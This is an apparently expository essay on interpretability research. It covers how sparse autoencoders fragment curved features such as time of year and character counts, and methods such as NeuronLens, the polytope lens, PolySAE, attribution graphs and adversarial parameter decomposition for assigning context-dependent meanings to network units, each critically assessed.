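Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten latents and the curve two accurate descriptions of the same thing. But describing the computation with latents means listing many interactions, whereas the curve needs only a rotation. They call the extra effort a "complexity tax". I think the curve also captures the meaning better, because the network represents "characters so far", while "between 35 and 55 characters" describes when one latent fires. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, reports similar hill-shaped responses and finds that automatic labels often miss these latents' role in counting.

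### Eight meanings for one circle

A short calculation shows why an SAE breaks up a curve. Suppose a network represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1, with every date equally common. Suppose also that an SAE has $n$ latents evenly spaced around the circle and can activate only one at a time, at whatever strength best reconstructs the point.

For a point at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest latent, the best strength is $\cos\theta$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$. The angle is never more than $\pi/n$, because each latent covers an arc of $2\pi/n$. Averaging over that arc gives

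$$\text{mean squared error} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

Every point has a squared length of 1, so we can read the error as a percentage:

| Latents | Time of year covered by each | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months | 18.2% |
| 8 | 6½ weeks | 5.0% |
| 16 | 3 weeks | 1.3% |
| 32 | 11 days | 0.3% |

The error never reaches zero, so adding another latent always reduces it. Someone who labelled the latents would find "spring" in the smallest dictionary, "early spring" in the next and "mid-March" in a larger one. Each label might predict its latent's activity very well, even though the network would still have only one feature, the time of year.

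Rotating all the latents around the circle by the same amount leaves the error unchanged, so one training run could produce a "mid-March" latent and another a "late March" latent equally well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why repeated training finds different latents. The character-count curve seems to be an exception. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided it in much the same way, and they suggest that the start of the line gives the latents a fixed starting point, which a circle doesn't have.

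Narrower latents lower the loss even when two can be active at once. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can then reconstruct the circle perfectly, but an SAE's usual sparsity penalty increases with total activation, which averages 1.27 with these four. With an ideal encoder, that average would fall to 1.05 with eight latents and 1.01 with sixteen, so the gains soon become tiny.

### Would a curve use up the dictionary?

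Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worried that an SAE might use its latents to divide a few common curves ever more finely and never represent rarer features. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents increased, until there were dozens.

In the circle calculation, going from 8 to 16 latents reduces the error by 3.7 percentage points, or about 0.46 points per added latent. A latent for a new yes-or-no feature of strength 1 removes the whole error, but only on inputs that contain the feature. If the time of year is present on one input in ten, each of the eight added latents reduces the average error as much as a latent for a yes-or-no feature present on one input in 2,200. An SAE would therefore subdivide the circle before learning any feature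 rarer than that.

In the paper's general model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a curved feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the loss on curved features falls so slowly that almost all the new latents go to them. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

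For the simple circle, doubling the latents cuts the error to roughly a quarter, so $\beta$ is about 2. The paper's rough estimates of $\alpha$ range from 0.07 to 0.7, all below 2, so a circle should not cause a lasting problem. Spheres in six to eight dimensions are more worrying because their measured $\beta$ is only about 0.05, below that whole range.

All of this assumes that every point is equally far from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis. The weekday experiments show that distances vary in real models, so Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against their worry.

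### What each SAE can see

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of SAEs that suggests why the distance matters. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. On a circle of fixed radius, that boundary can cut off a short arc, so the latent can fire on just that part of the circle. If distances vary, a point at distance 2 from the origin and 60° from the latent's direction gives the latent the same input as a point at distance 1 exactly in that direction, since $2\cos 60° = 1$. No single threshold can then pick out a narrow range of angles.

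A TopK SAE works differently because it keeps only the k most active latents. If the latents have equal length and only one is active at a time, the active one is always the closest in angle to the input, however far away it is. The circle calculation therefore still applies in full, and extra latents should keep helping. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so their reassuring result may not apply to TopK SAEs.

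Flat boundaries also make it hard to represent the middle of a scale. If temperature lay along a straight line, a ReLU latent could fire on everything above 15°C, but not on 15 to 20°C alone. If temperature lay along a curve, the latent could fire on just that range. The hill-shaped responses of the character-count latents thus depend on the curve as well as on the SAE.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points, each cluster representing a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1) when a flat boundary could separate it from the rest. They never scored above 0.5 on a cluster closer to the centre that no flat boundary could separate. TopK had trouble with concepts of different complexity because it uses the same number of latents for every input. It accounted for 80% of the variation in a cluster only when it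 used more latents than the cluster had dimensions.

They also designed their own SAE, SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a learned reference point. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. But SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and it sometimes divided one cluster into several. It suits concepts that form clusters, and I expect it to cut a continuous curve into pieces around its reference points, much as the other designs do. So even if a design finds clusters well, it may not be a reliable test of whether there are any.

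### Years, colours and temperatures

Bhalla and colleagues studied how SAEs represent curved features in Llama-3.1-8B. They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curve, as the horizontal and vertical axes do for a circle. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch and hardly overlaps with the others. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group is enough to span the curve.

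In artificial data, the outcome depended on how many latents could be active, and capture worked best at an intermediate number. In Llama, the five types of SAE tested mostly produced dilution. Among latents for calendar years, some covered a particular decade, while others fired on years with the same last digit. The second kind would look polysemantic to anyone who expected a latent to stand for one period. But a model could well use the last digit of a year, so an SAE's divisions aren't always arbitrary stretches of a curve.

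Some concepts in this study, such as temperature and colour, are continuous. When the researchers moved activations smoothly between the averages for different values, the model's descriptions of temperature and its names for colours also changed gradually. That fits a continuous feature but can't establish one, because they saw the same smooth change between Wednesday and Thursday, where Gupta and colleagues found two separate states. It would be useful to run the early-layer staircase test on temperature next, because it could show whether the model has a continuous scale or a handful of states such as "cold" and "warm".

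Until there are SAEs that look for curves directly, Bhalla and colleagues suggest taking an SAE's latents and grouping those that represent parts of the same curve. Their method groups latents that fire together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. Similarity of direction is a poor guide, because latents for distant parts of one curve can point in very different directions. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, although they warn that it is unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things.

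It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. A model could be entirely confident that a measurement is imprecise, so a strong activation in this group doesn't show how sure the model is.

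## Can context settle what a unit means?

In "The bat flew out of the cave," the rest of the sentence makes it clear that "bat" means the animal, although the word itself still has two meanings. Units may work the same way. If so, we could use context to work out what each activation of a polysemantic neuron stands for, without splitting the neuron.

Researchers have tried to settle what a unit means using several kinds of context, such as the strength of the activation and the weights the network uses on a given input. Some methods choose between meanings listed in advance, as a listener does on hearing "bat". Others state a rule that also covers new cases, just as "I" refers to whoever is speaking. A method can also describe each input separately, without giving a rule for the next one.

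### Different strengths for different meanings

The nearest piece of context is the size of the activation itself. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* presents NeuronLens, a method that gives each concept its own range of a neuron's activation. For a concept such as sports news, it takes the neuron's average activation $\mu$ on labelled examples and the standard deviation $\sigma$. The concept's range is then

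$$\mu - 2.5\sigma \quad \text{to} \quad \mu + 2.5\sigma,$$

which contains about 99% of the examples if the activations follow a normal distribution, as they roughly do.

To test the ranges, the researchers tried to make a model fail on one concept and leave the others intact. They set many neurons in the next-to-last layer to zero, either on every input or only when the activation fell within the target concept's range. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

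| Model and dataset | Target, always zero | Others, always zero | Target, zero in range | Others, zero in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia categories | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Restricting edits to ranges clearly helps, but much of this result is to be expected from how the method works. A range covers nearly all of the target concept's activations, so editing within it impairs the target about as much as editing all activations would. The range misses some of the activations for other concepts, so those are impaired less. The experiment shows that the concepts differ in typical activation, but not that later layers treat each range as having a separate meaning.

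Ranges also overlap. If two concepts have the same standard deviation, their averages must be $5\sigma$ apart for their ranges not to overlap. With averages $2\sigma$ apart, about 69% of the second concept's activations fall within the first concept's range. An activation halfway between the averages is equally likely under either concept, so its size can't determine which one is present.

The overlap varies widely. For BERT on encyclopedia categories, 86% of the comparisons between concepts showed an overlap of less than a quarter. For Llama on emotions, only 4% did, and 42% showed an overlap of more than three quarters. In GPT-2, neuron 675's activations for all the news topics overlap completely, so NeuronLens can't separate its meanings.

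A neuron can have a single meaning even if different concepts activate it in separate ranges. "Cold", "mild" and "hot" occupy different ranges of a thermometer, but every reading represents temperature. A neuron in Llama may be similar. In the middle of its activation range for business news, the texts were about brokers and company earnings. Lower in the range they leaned towards world affairs, and higher up they leaned towards software and chips. The paper presents this as a move from one concept to another, but the same pattern would appear if the neuron represented a single quantity that tends to be higher for technology than for business.

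The paper's definition of "polysemantic" doesn't help settle what a neuron means. It counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class, so a neuron that is active on nearly all text would qualify, whatever its meaning. NeuronLens chooses between meanings fixed by the dataset's labels, which may not match what the neuron responds to.

### A different meaning in each region

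When activation size can't separate two meanings, other neurons may. A small made-up network shows how. Let $x$ be the activation of a neuron that fires on both cats and cars, and let $c$ be 1 if the rest of the picture suggests an animal and 0 if it doesn't. Two later neurons compute

$$\text{cat} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2c - 2), \qquad \text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2c).$$

Suppose $x = 1$. In an animal setting, the cat neuron has an activation of 1 and the car neuron has an activation of 0. Without an animal setting, these values are reversed. The network itself uses context to resolve the ambiguity, much as a listener does with "bat". But if $x$ rises to 3 in the animal setting, both later neurons fire, and context no longer resolves the ambiguity.

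*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes how any ReLU network divides the space of a given layer's activations into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Each neuron in the later layers is either on or off, and the boundaries between these two states form the sides of the polytopes. Within one polytope no later neuron switches on or off, so the rest of the network acts as a single linear map plus a constant. Moving along a given direction therefore has the same effect everywhere in that polytope, but may have a different effect in another.

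Neighbouring polytopes differ by the state of just one neuron, so they usually transform activations in similar ways. Black and colleagues therefore propose a group of nearby polytopes as the thing that has a single meaning. They tested three predictions:

- **A polysemantic direction should pass through several monosemantic regions.** They grouped nearby activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2, and most groups looked monosemantic, such as one for strings of DNA letters. Grouping by the on/off states alone also brought together inputs with similar meanings.
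- **Boundaries should be denser between classes than within them.** In InceptionV1 they were, by a small but statistically clear margin that grew in later layers. An untrained network didn't show this.
- **Scaling an activation up or down should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense.** This was only partly true. Boundaries were densest about halfway down to zero, but the class also changed at large scales, where there were few boundaries.

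Black and colleagues also extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 and found them largely monosemantic across regions. This complicates the evidence for regions, because a direction that keeps its meaning everywhere doesn't need a region to settle what it means. Regions matter most for directions whose meaning varies, which include many single neurons.

The main difficulty is that the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A complete list of polytopes and their linear maps would describe the network exactly, but almost one input at a time. Merging nearby polytopes shortens the list, but someone then has to decide how close they must be to merge, as with any method that groups a neuron's inputs. Black and colleagues say they are not sure whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

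### "It was the best of times"

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, adopts the idea that a unit can have a clear meaning locally even if its inputs are mixed overall. Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter language model whose units are meant to be readable from the start. Each unit in its feed-forward layers combines two values between 0 and 1, $A$ and $B$. Some units compute $A \times B$, which is high only when both are high, and others compute $A \times (1 - B)$, which is high only when $A$ is high and $B$ is low.

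Oskin then examined how the model processes one prompt, "It was the best of times, it was the", which it completes with "worst". A tuned lens, a trained translation from a layer's activations into words, linked an early layer's output to "worst" and a slightly later one to "opposite". Without this translation, only the last three layers showed anything relevant. Oskin concludes that the middle layers determine that an opposite is needed and the final layers select the word.

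The story is plausible, but the method could have favoured it. For the tuned lens, Oskin read each layer at whichever word in the prompt gave the most relevant result, while the plain reading used only the final word. The layer that yielded "opposite" also yielded a line break, "exact", "last" and "after". A reader who already knows the completion will naturally pick "opposite" from that list.

Across the model, 78% of the values that the feed-forward units combine were decisive detectors, meaning they were usually close to 0 or 1 and changed with the input. Only 39% of the units' outputs translated into a recognisable category of words, or 65% when Oskin also allowed the tuned lens. A decisive detector can still be ambiguous, just as the word "bat" applies decisively to both an animal and a piece of sports equipment.

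The reading of this prompt describes one input. But the units themselves contain rules, because multiplying two values makes the effect of one depend on the other. Oskin set up one unit so that $A$ responded to "king" and $B$ to "France". The unit's output peaked at 0.35 in contexts with both words and was exactly 0 in contexts with only one.

### How coffee changes a star

Multiplication can also give an SAE's latents a meaning that depends on context. In an ordinary SAE, a latent always adds the same direction to the reconstruction. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for latents that are active together. Leaving out the terms for squares and for three latents, the reconstruction is

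$$r = m + \sum_i z_i d_i + \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j b_{ij},$$

where $b_{ij}$ is an extra direction for the pair. If the latent for "star" is active without the latent for "coffee", it contributes its usual direction. If both are active, the product adds a further direction, which can stand for Starbucks. A three-way term lets the model's "stars" combine with latents for "proved" and "reputation" in a sentence about David Bowie, where the stars are celebrities.

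With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, far too many for each to have its own trained direction. PolySAE builds all the pair directions from a shared set, typically of 64 directions, which adds only about 3% to the size of an SAE for GPT-2. It can therefore assign an extra direction even to two latents that never fired together in training.

This is a real rule for context dependence, since the same fixed terms apply to every input. The evidence that it captures meaning is mixed. Single latents predicted labels such as news topics better than those of ordinary SAEs in all 12 comparisons, but the size of the improvement varied. For one type of SAE, the average F1 score rose from 67.1% to 77.9% on GPT-2 but only from 67.7% to 68.4% on Gemma-2-2B.

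Koromilas and colleagues also found that the strength of a pair's extra direction hardly correlates with how often the two latents fire together ($r = 0.06$), whereas the covariance of an ordinary SAE's activations correlates strongly ($r = 0.82$). They conclude that PolySAE captures composition rather than co-occurrence. But covariance is itself a measure of firing together, so its high correlation is unsurprising. Random strengths would also have a correlation near zero, so the low correlation rules out co-occurrence as the explanation but doesn't support composition.

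In a more direct check, a language model rated whether a pair's extra direction matched the idea that the two latents suggest together. About 12% of pairs (8,550 of 70,000) scored above 0.9 out of 1. We would need to know how often random pairs score that high with the same model to interpret this figure. Each token activates 64 latents, which form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, so a search through them will often find one that sounds apt.

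Finally, Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 by adding the directions of two latents to its activations. Adding those for "Canada" and "oil" made it name the Keystone pipeline. Across 324 cases, the intended word rose in the model's ranking of possible next words in 230 and fell in 3. However, they added only the two directions, $d_i + d_j$, and left out the product term, which is what makes a latent's meaning depend on context. The experiment is evidence that PolySAE learns useful directions, but it doesn't test that term.

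### Meaning as use

All these methods interpret a unit by its context when it fires. Another approach looks at the effects of its firing. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that, in most cases, a word's meaning is its use in the language. Applied to networks, this suggests that a unit's meaning depends on how later computation uses it.

After studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, one researcher argued that a latent's meaning may not be the same throughout a network. Several latents in the circuit seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. The researcher argued that a latent can have the broader meaning within this circuit, whatever its strongest examples look like.

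The argument is a good reason to distrust lists of strong examples, but it doesn't show that a latent has a new meaning for every use. A school uses a child's date of birth to choose a class, and an airline uses it to choose a fare, but the date means the same to both. Suppose a latent fires on "children" and "women". One part of the network might use it to choose "are" over "is", and another to choose "who" over "which". "Several people" explains both uses, so the latent could have one meaning that the two parts use differently. We need two meanings only when no single description explains the uses.

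*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* applies this approach by defining a latent's meaning through its causes and effects. When the researchers removed certain "plural" latents from the activations on a plural subject, as in "the men in the park", Pythia-70M chose singular verbs. Adding them to a singular subject made it choose plural verbs, and larger models gave similar results. The latents for "singular" had less effect, which suggests that the model treats singular as the default and marks only the plural.

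All the latents that fired on plural nouns seemed, from their inputs, to mean "plural", but some had no effect on the verb. Another latent helped to produce a plural verb only when other words came between the subject and the verb. Anyone can check this rule about context on new sentences.

The study also shows that a researcher can easily find the wrong meaning by looking at too narrow a context. Comparing only "is" and "are" can pick out latents that help with forms like "is playing" rather than latents for grammatical number. One apparent "plural" latent responded specifically to nouns for people, such as "children". The researchers therefore used many pairs of verbs and several kinds of sentence.

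### A map of one prompt

An attribution graph records such uses for a single prompt. Researchers at Anthropic developed these graphs for language models in 2025. Each point in the graph is an active unit, and each link estimates how much one unit contributed to another. A common estimate multiplies the first unit's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the second unit's activation changes with the first's.

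In the made-up network with the cat and car neurons, this works well, within limits. With $x = 1$ in an animal setting, the ambiguous neuron's link to the cat neuron has strength 1 and its link to the car neuron has strength 0. Without the animal setting, the strengths are reversed. Each graph therefore correctly shows what the neuron means for its own picture.

But neither graph contains the rule. In the animal setting, the car neuron stays off only because of the context $c$. A small change in $c$ wouldn't switch the neuron on, so the gradient is zero and the graph has no link from $c$ to it. Someone with only this graph couldn't predict what would happen in another setting.

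Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that their own graphs show how strongly one unit influenced another but not how the second unit's activation depends on the first's. Nobody could therefore compute the model's output from a graph without the original model. Gradients can also understate a unit's importance when an attention head already puts almost all its attention in one place, because small changes then have little effect.

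An attribution graph describes what a unit does on one input. That can be a useful first step, but to find a rule that holds across inputs, researchers have to compare graphs from many prompts and then test any pattern they seem to share.

### Reading the weights

A network has the same weights whatever the input, so any rule for using context must be in the weights. Parameter decomposition is meant to divide the weights into parts that each do one job, with only a few parts in use at a time. The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, needed too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented a more practical version that was better at finding known mechanisms in toy models.

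The newest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple parts, or subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

$$W \approx u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top + u_3 v_3^\top + \dots$$

Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activation extends along $v$ and adds a proportional amount of $u$ to the output. A second trained network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each input. Training favours few important subcomponents. It also requires the output to stay about the same when any combination of the unimportant ones is partly or wholly removed, including combinations that an optimiser has chosen to change the output as much as possible.

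Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters. VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which about 205 mattered for a typical token. Keeping only the important subcomponents raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had reached that range after 8% to 12% of its training, so the important subcomponents leave out a good deal of what the model does.

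The attention layers provide a clear example of a rule for context. One subcomponent responds to forms of "to be", such as "is", and another responds to the word "it". Their joint effect on how much attention "is" pays to "it" is a product:

$$(\text{response to "is"}) \times (\text{fixed strength}) \times (\text{response to "it"})$$

The fixed strength also depends on how far apart the words are. PolySAE adds products to describe activations, but this product comes from how attention works, so the rule is part of the network itself.

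Some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated jobs, one for inputs that extend along $v$ in the positive direction and one for the negative direction. In these cases the sign chooses between two fixed meanings. To discourage this, Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on subcomponents that are important often. For a fully important subcomponent, the cost of being used on $n$ tokens is proportional to

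$$n \log_2(1 + n).$$

One subcomponent that is used on 1,000 tokens incurs a penalty of about 9,970, while two that are used on 500 tokens each incur a combined penalty of about 8,970. Splitting a subcomponent by job therefore lowers the penalty by about 10%.

The same saving can favor splitting a general meaning into narrower ones. Suppose cats and dogs are represented by perpendicular input directions, and one subcomponent adds an "animal" direction to the output for both. VPD could replace it with two subcomponents, one for cats and one for dogs, that each add the same "animal" direction. Removing the dog subcomponent would not change the output for a picture of a cat, so the split would pass the removal test.

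In practice, the division does seem to stop. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 of them were active at least once in a million tokens. By contrast, two kinds of transcoder, which are relatives of SAEs, used more latents as the dictionary grew. VPD's stable count is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method stopped at the right place.

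VPD comes closest to describing how the network itself uses context, because its subcomponents are fixed and add up to the network's real weights. The description is still incomplete, because a second trained network determines which subcomponents matter on a given input, and nobody has explained how.

### Can any unit have any number of meanings?

With enough context, we can give any unit as many meanings as we like. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an input distinguish more than a million contexts, and we could give a neuron a different meaning in each. At the extreme, every input is its own context. The neuron then means "this cat" in one photograph and "that car" in the next, and no observation could count against the description. A listener who hears "bat" doesn't have this freedom, because context only selects among meanings that speakers already share.

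Bushnaq and colleagues construct such a case for weights. They imagine a separate component for each training input, which produces the right output for that input and is unimportant for all others. Together, these components would reproduce the network's behaviour on the training data perfectly. But they would be a table of inputs and answers, which anyone could make without looking inside the network.

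A network with a single weight shows how the removal test excludes this. Suppose the weight is 3, and we split it into an invented component of 3 for the first input, another of 3 for the second, and a remainder of −3, which add up to 3 as required. On the first input, only the first component is supposed to matter, and it gives the right output by itself. But if the second component and the remainder don't matter there, removing only the remainder should also leave the output unchanged. Instead, it raises the weight to 6 and doubles the output, so the invented components fail the test.

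### Predicting new cases

The simplest protection is to fix a unit's meanings, and the rule for choosing between them, before looking at the inputs that will test them. The rule is needed because a table of old inputs can't be used to interpret the unit on a new one. For the prompt about the best of times, we would decide in advance which word to read at each layer, then try the same reading on other pairs of opposites.

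Tests on new combinations are especially informative. PolySAE has an extra direction for every pair of latents, so researchers could pick pairs that never fired together in training, write text that activates both, and check whether the product term improves the reconstruction. For NeuronLens, they could set a neuron's ranges on one collection of news and test them on other kinds of text, since a meaning that fits one dataset may not fit another, as with the BERT neurons.

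### Paying for each meaning

New inputs don't rule out needless meanings that predict well. If we split "aunt" into "maternal aunt" and "paternal aunt", the two meanings will still fit new aunts. To exclude needless meanings, we can penalize longer descriptions and keep an extra meaning only if it improves prediction enough to outweigh the added length.

Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 inputs, and we want to describe its effect on later layers. In one network, it favours "cat" on half of the inputs and "car" on the other half. In a second network, it has the same effect every time. Suppose also that a rule for telling two kinds of input apart takes 50 bits to state and is right 99% of the time. With these invented numbers, the costs in bits are:

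| Description | Effect differs | Effect is always the same |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | 1,000 | 0 |
| Two meanings and a rule | 131 | 50 |
| A separate entry for each input | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If we give a neuron one meaning, we need an extra bit per input to record which effect occurred, unless the effect never changes. For the first neuron, that takes 1,000 bits. The rule for choosing between two meanings replaces them with 50 bits to state the rule and about 81 to correct its mistakes. Two meanings therefore describe the first neuron better, which makes it ambiguous, and one meaning describes the second better, which makes it general. A separate entry for each input is not the best description of either neuron.

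The result depends on what we choose to describe. An SAE is optimized to give short descriptions of activations, and VPD to give short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that neither is the same as a short description of the computation, which is what we want to understand. They know of no good general measure of how simple a part of a computation is.

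### Changing the context

A rule about context should also hold when an experiment changes only the context. In the made-up network, if we keep the ambiguous neuron at 1 and switch the context from animal to no animal, the neuron's effect should change from "cat" to "car".

VPD's removal test is a demanding version of this, and the current decomposition passes it only in part. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to remove, then measured how much the model's predictions changed. On a standard measure where 0 means identical predictions, the difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Removing some combination of these subcomponents can therefore severely disrupt the model's output.

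Perfect resistance may be too strict a requirement, because an optimiser can add up tiny amounts of noise from thousands of unused parts until they change the answer, even if the description is sound for every practical purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest testing the combinations of parts that people might realistically remove. This is sensible if researchers choose the combinations before they see the results. Otherwise, they could excuse any failure as unrealistic.

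A removal that changes nothing can also mislead. In Oskin's model, switching off one of the units that compute $A \times B$ typically had almost no effect on the prediction loss, but switching off all of them raised it by 0.65. In the first layer, many units computed nearly the same thing, so the others could make up for a missing one. To test what such a unit means, researchers have to change its near-copies along with it.
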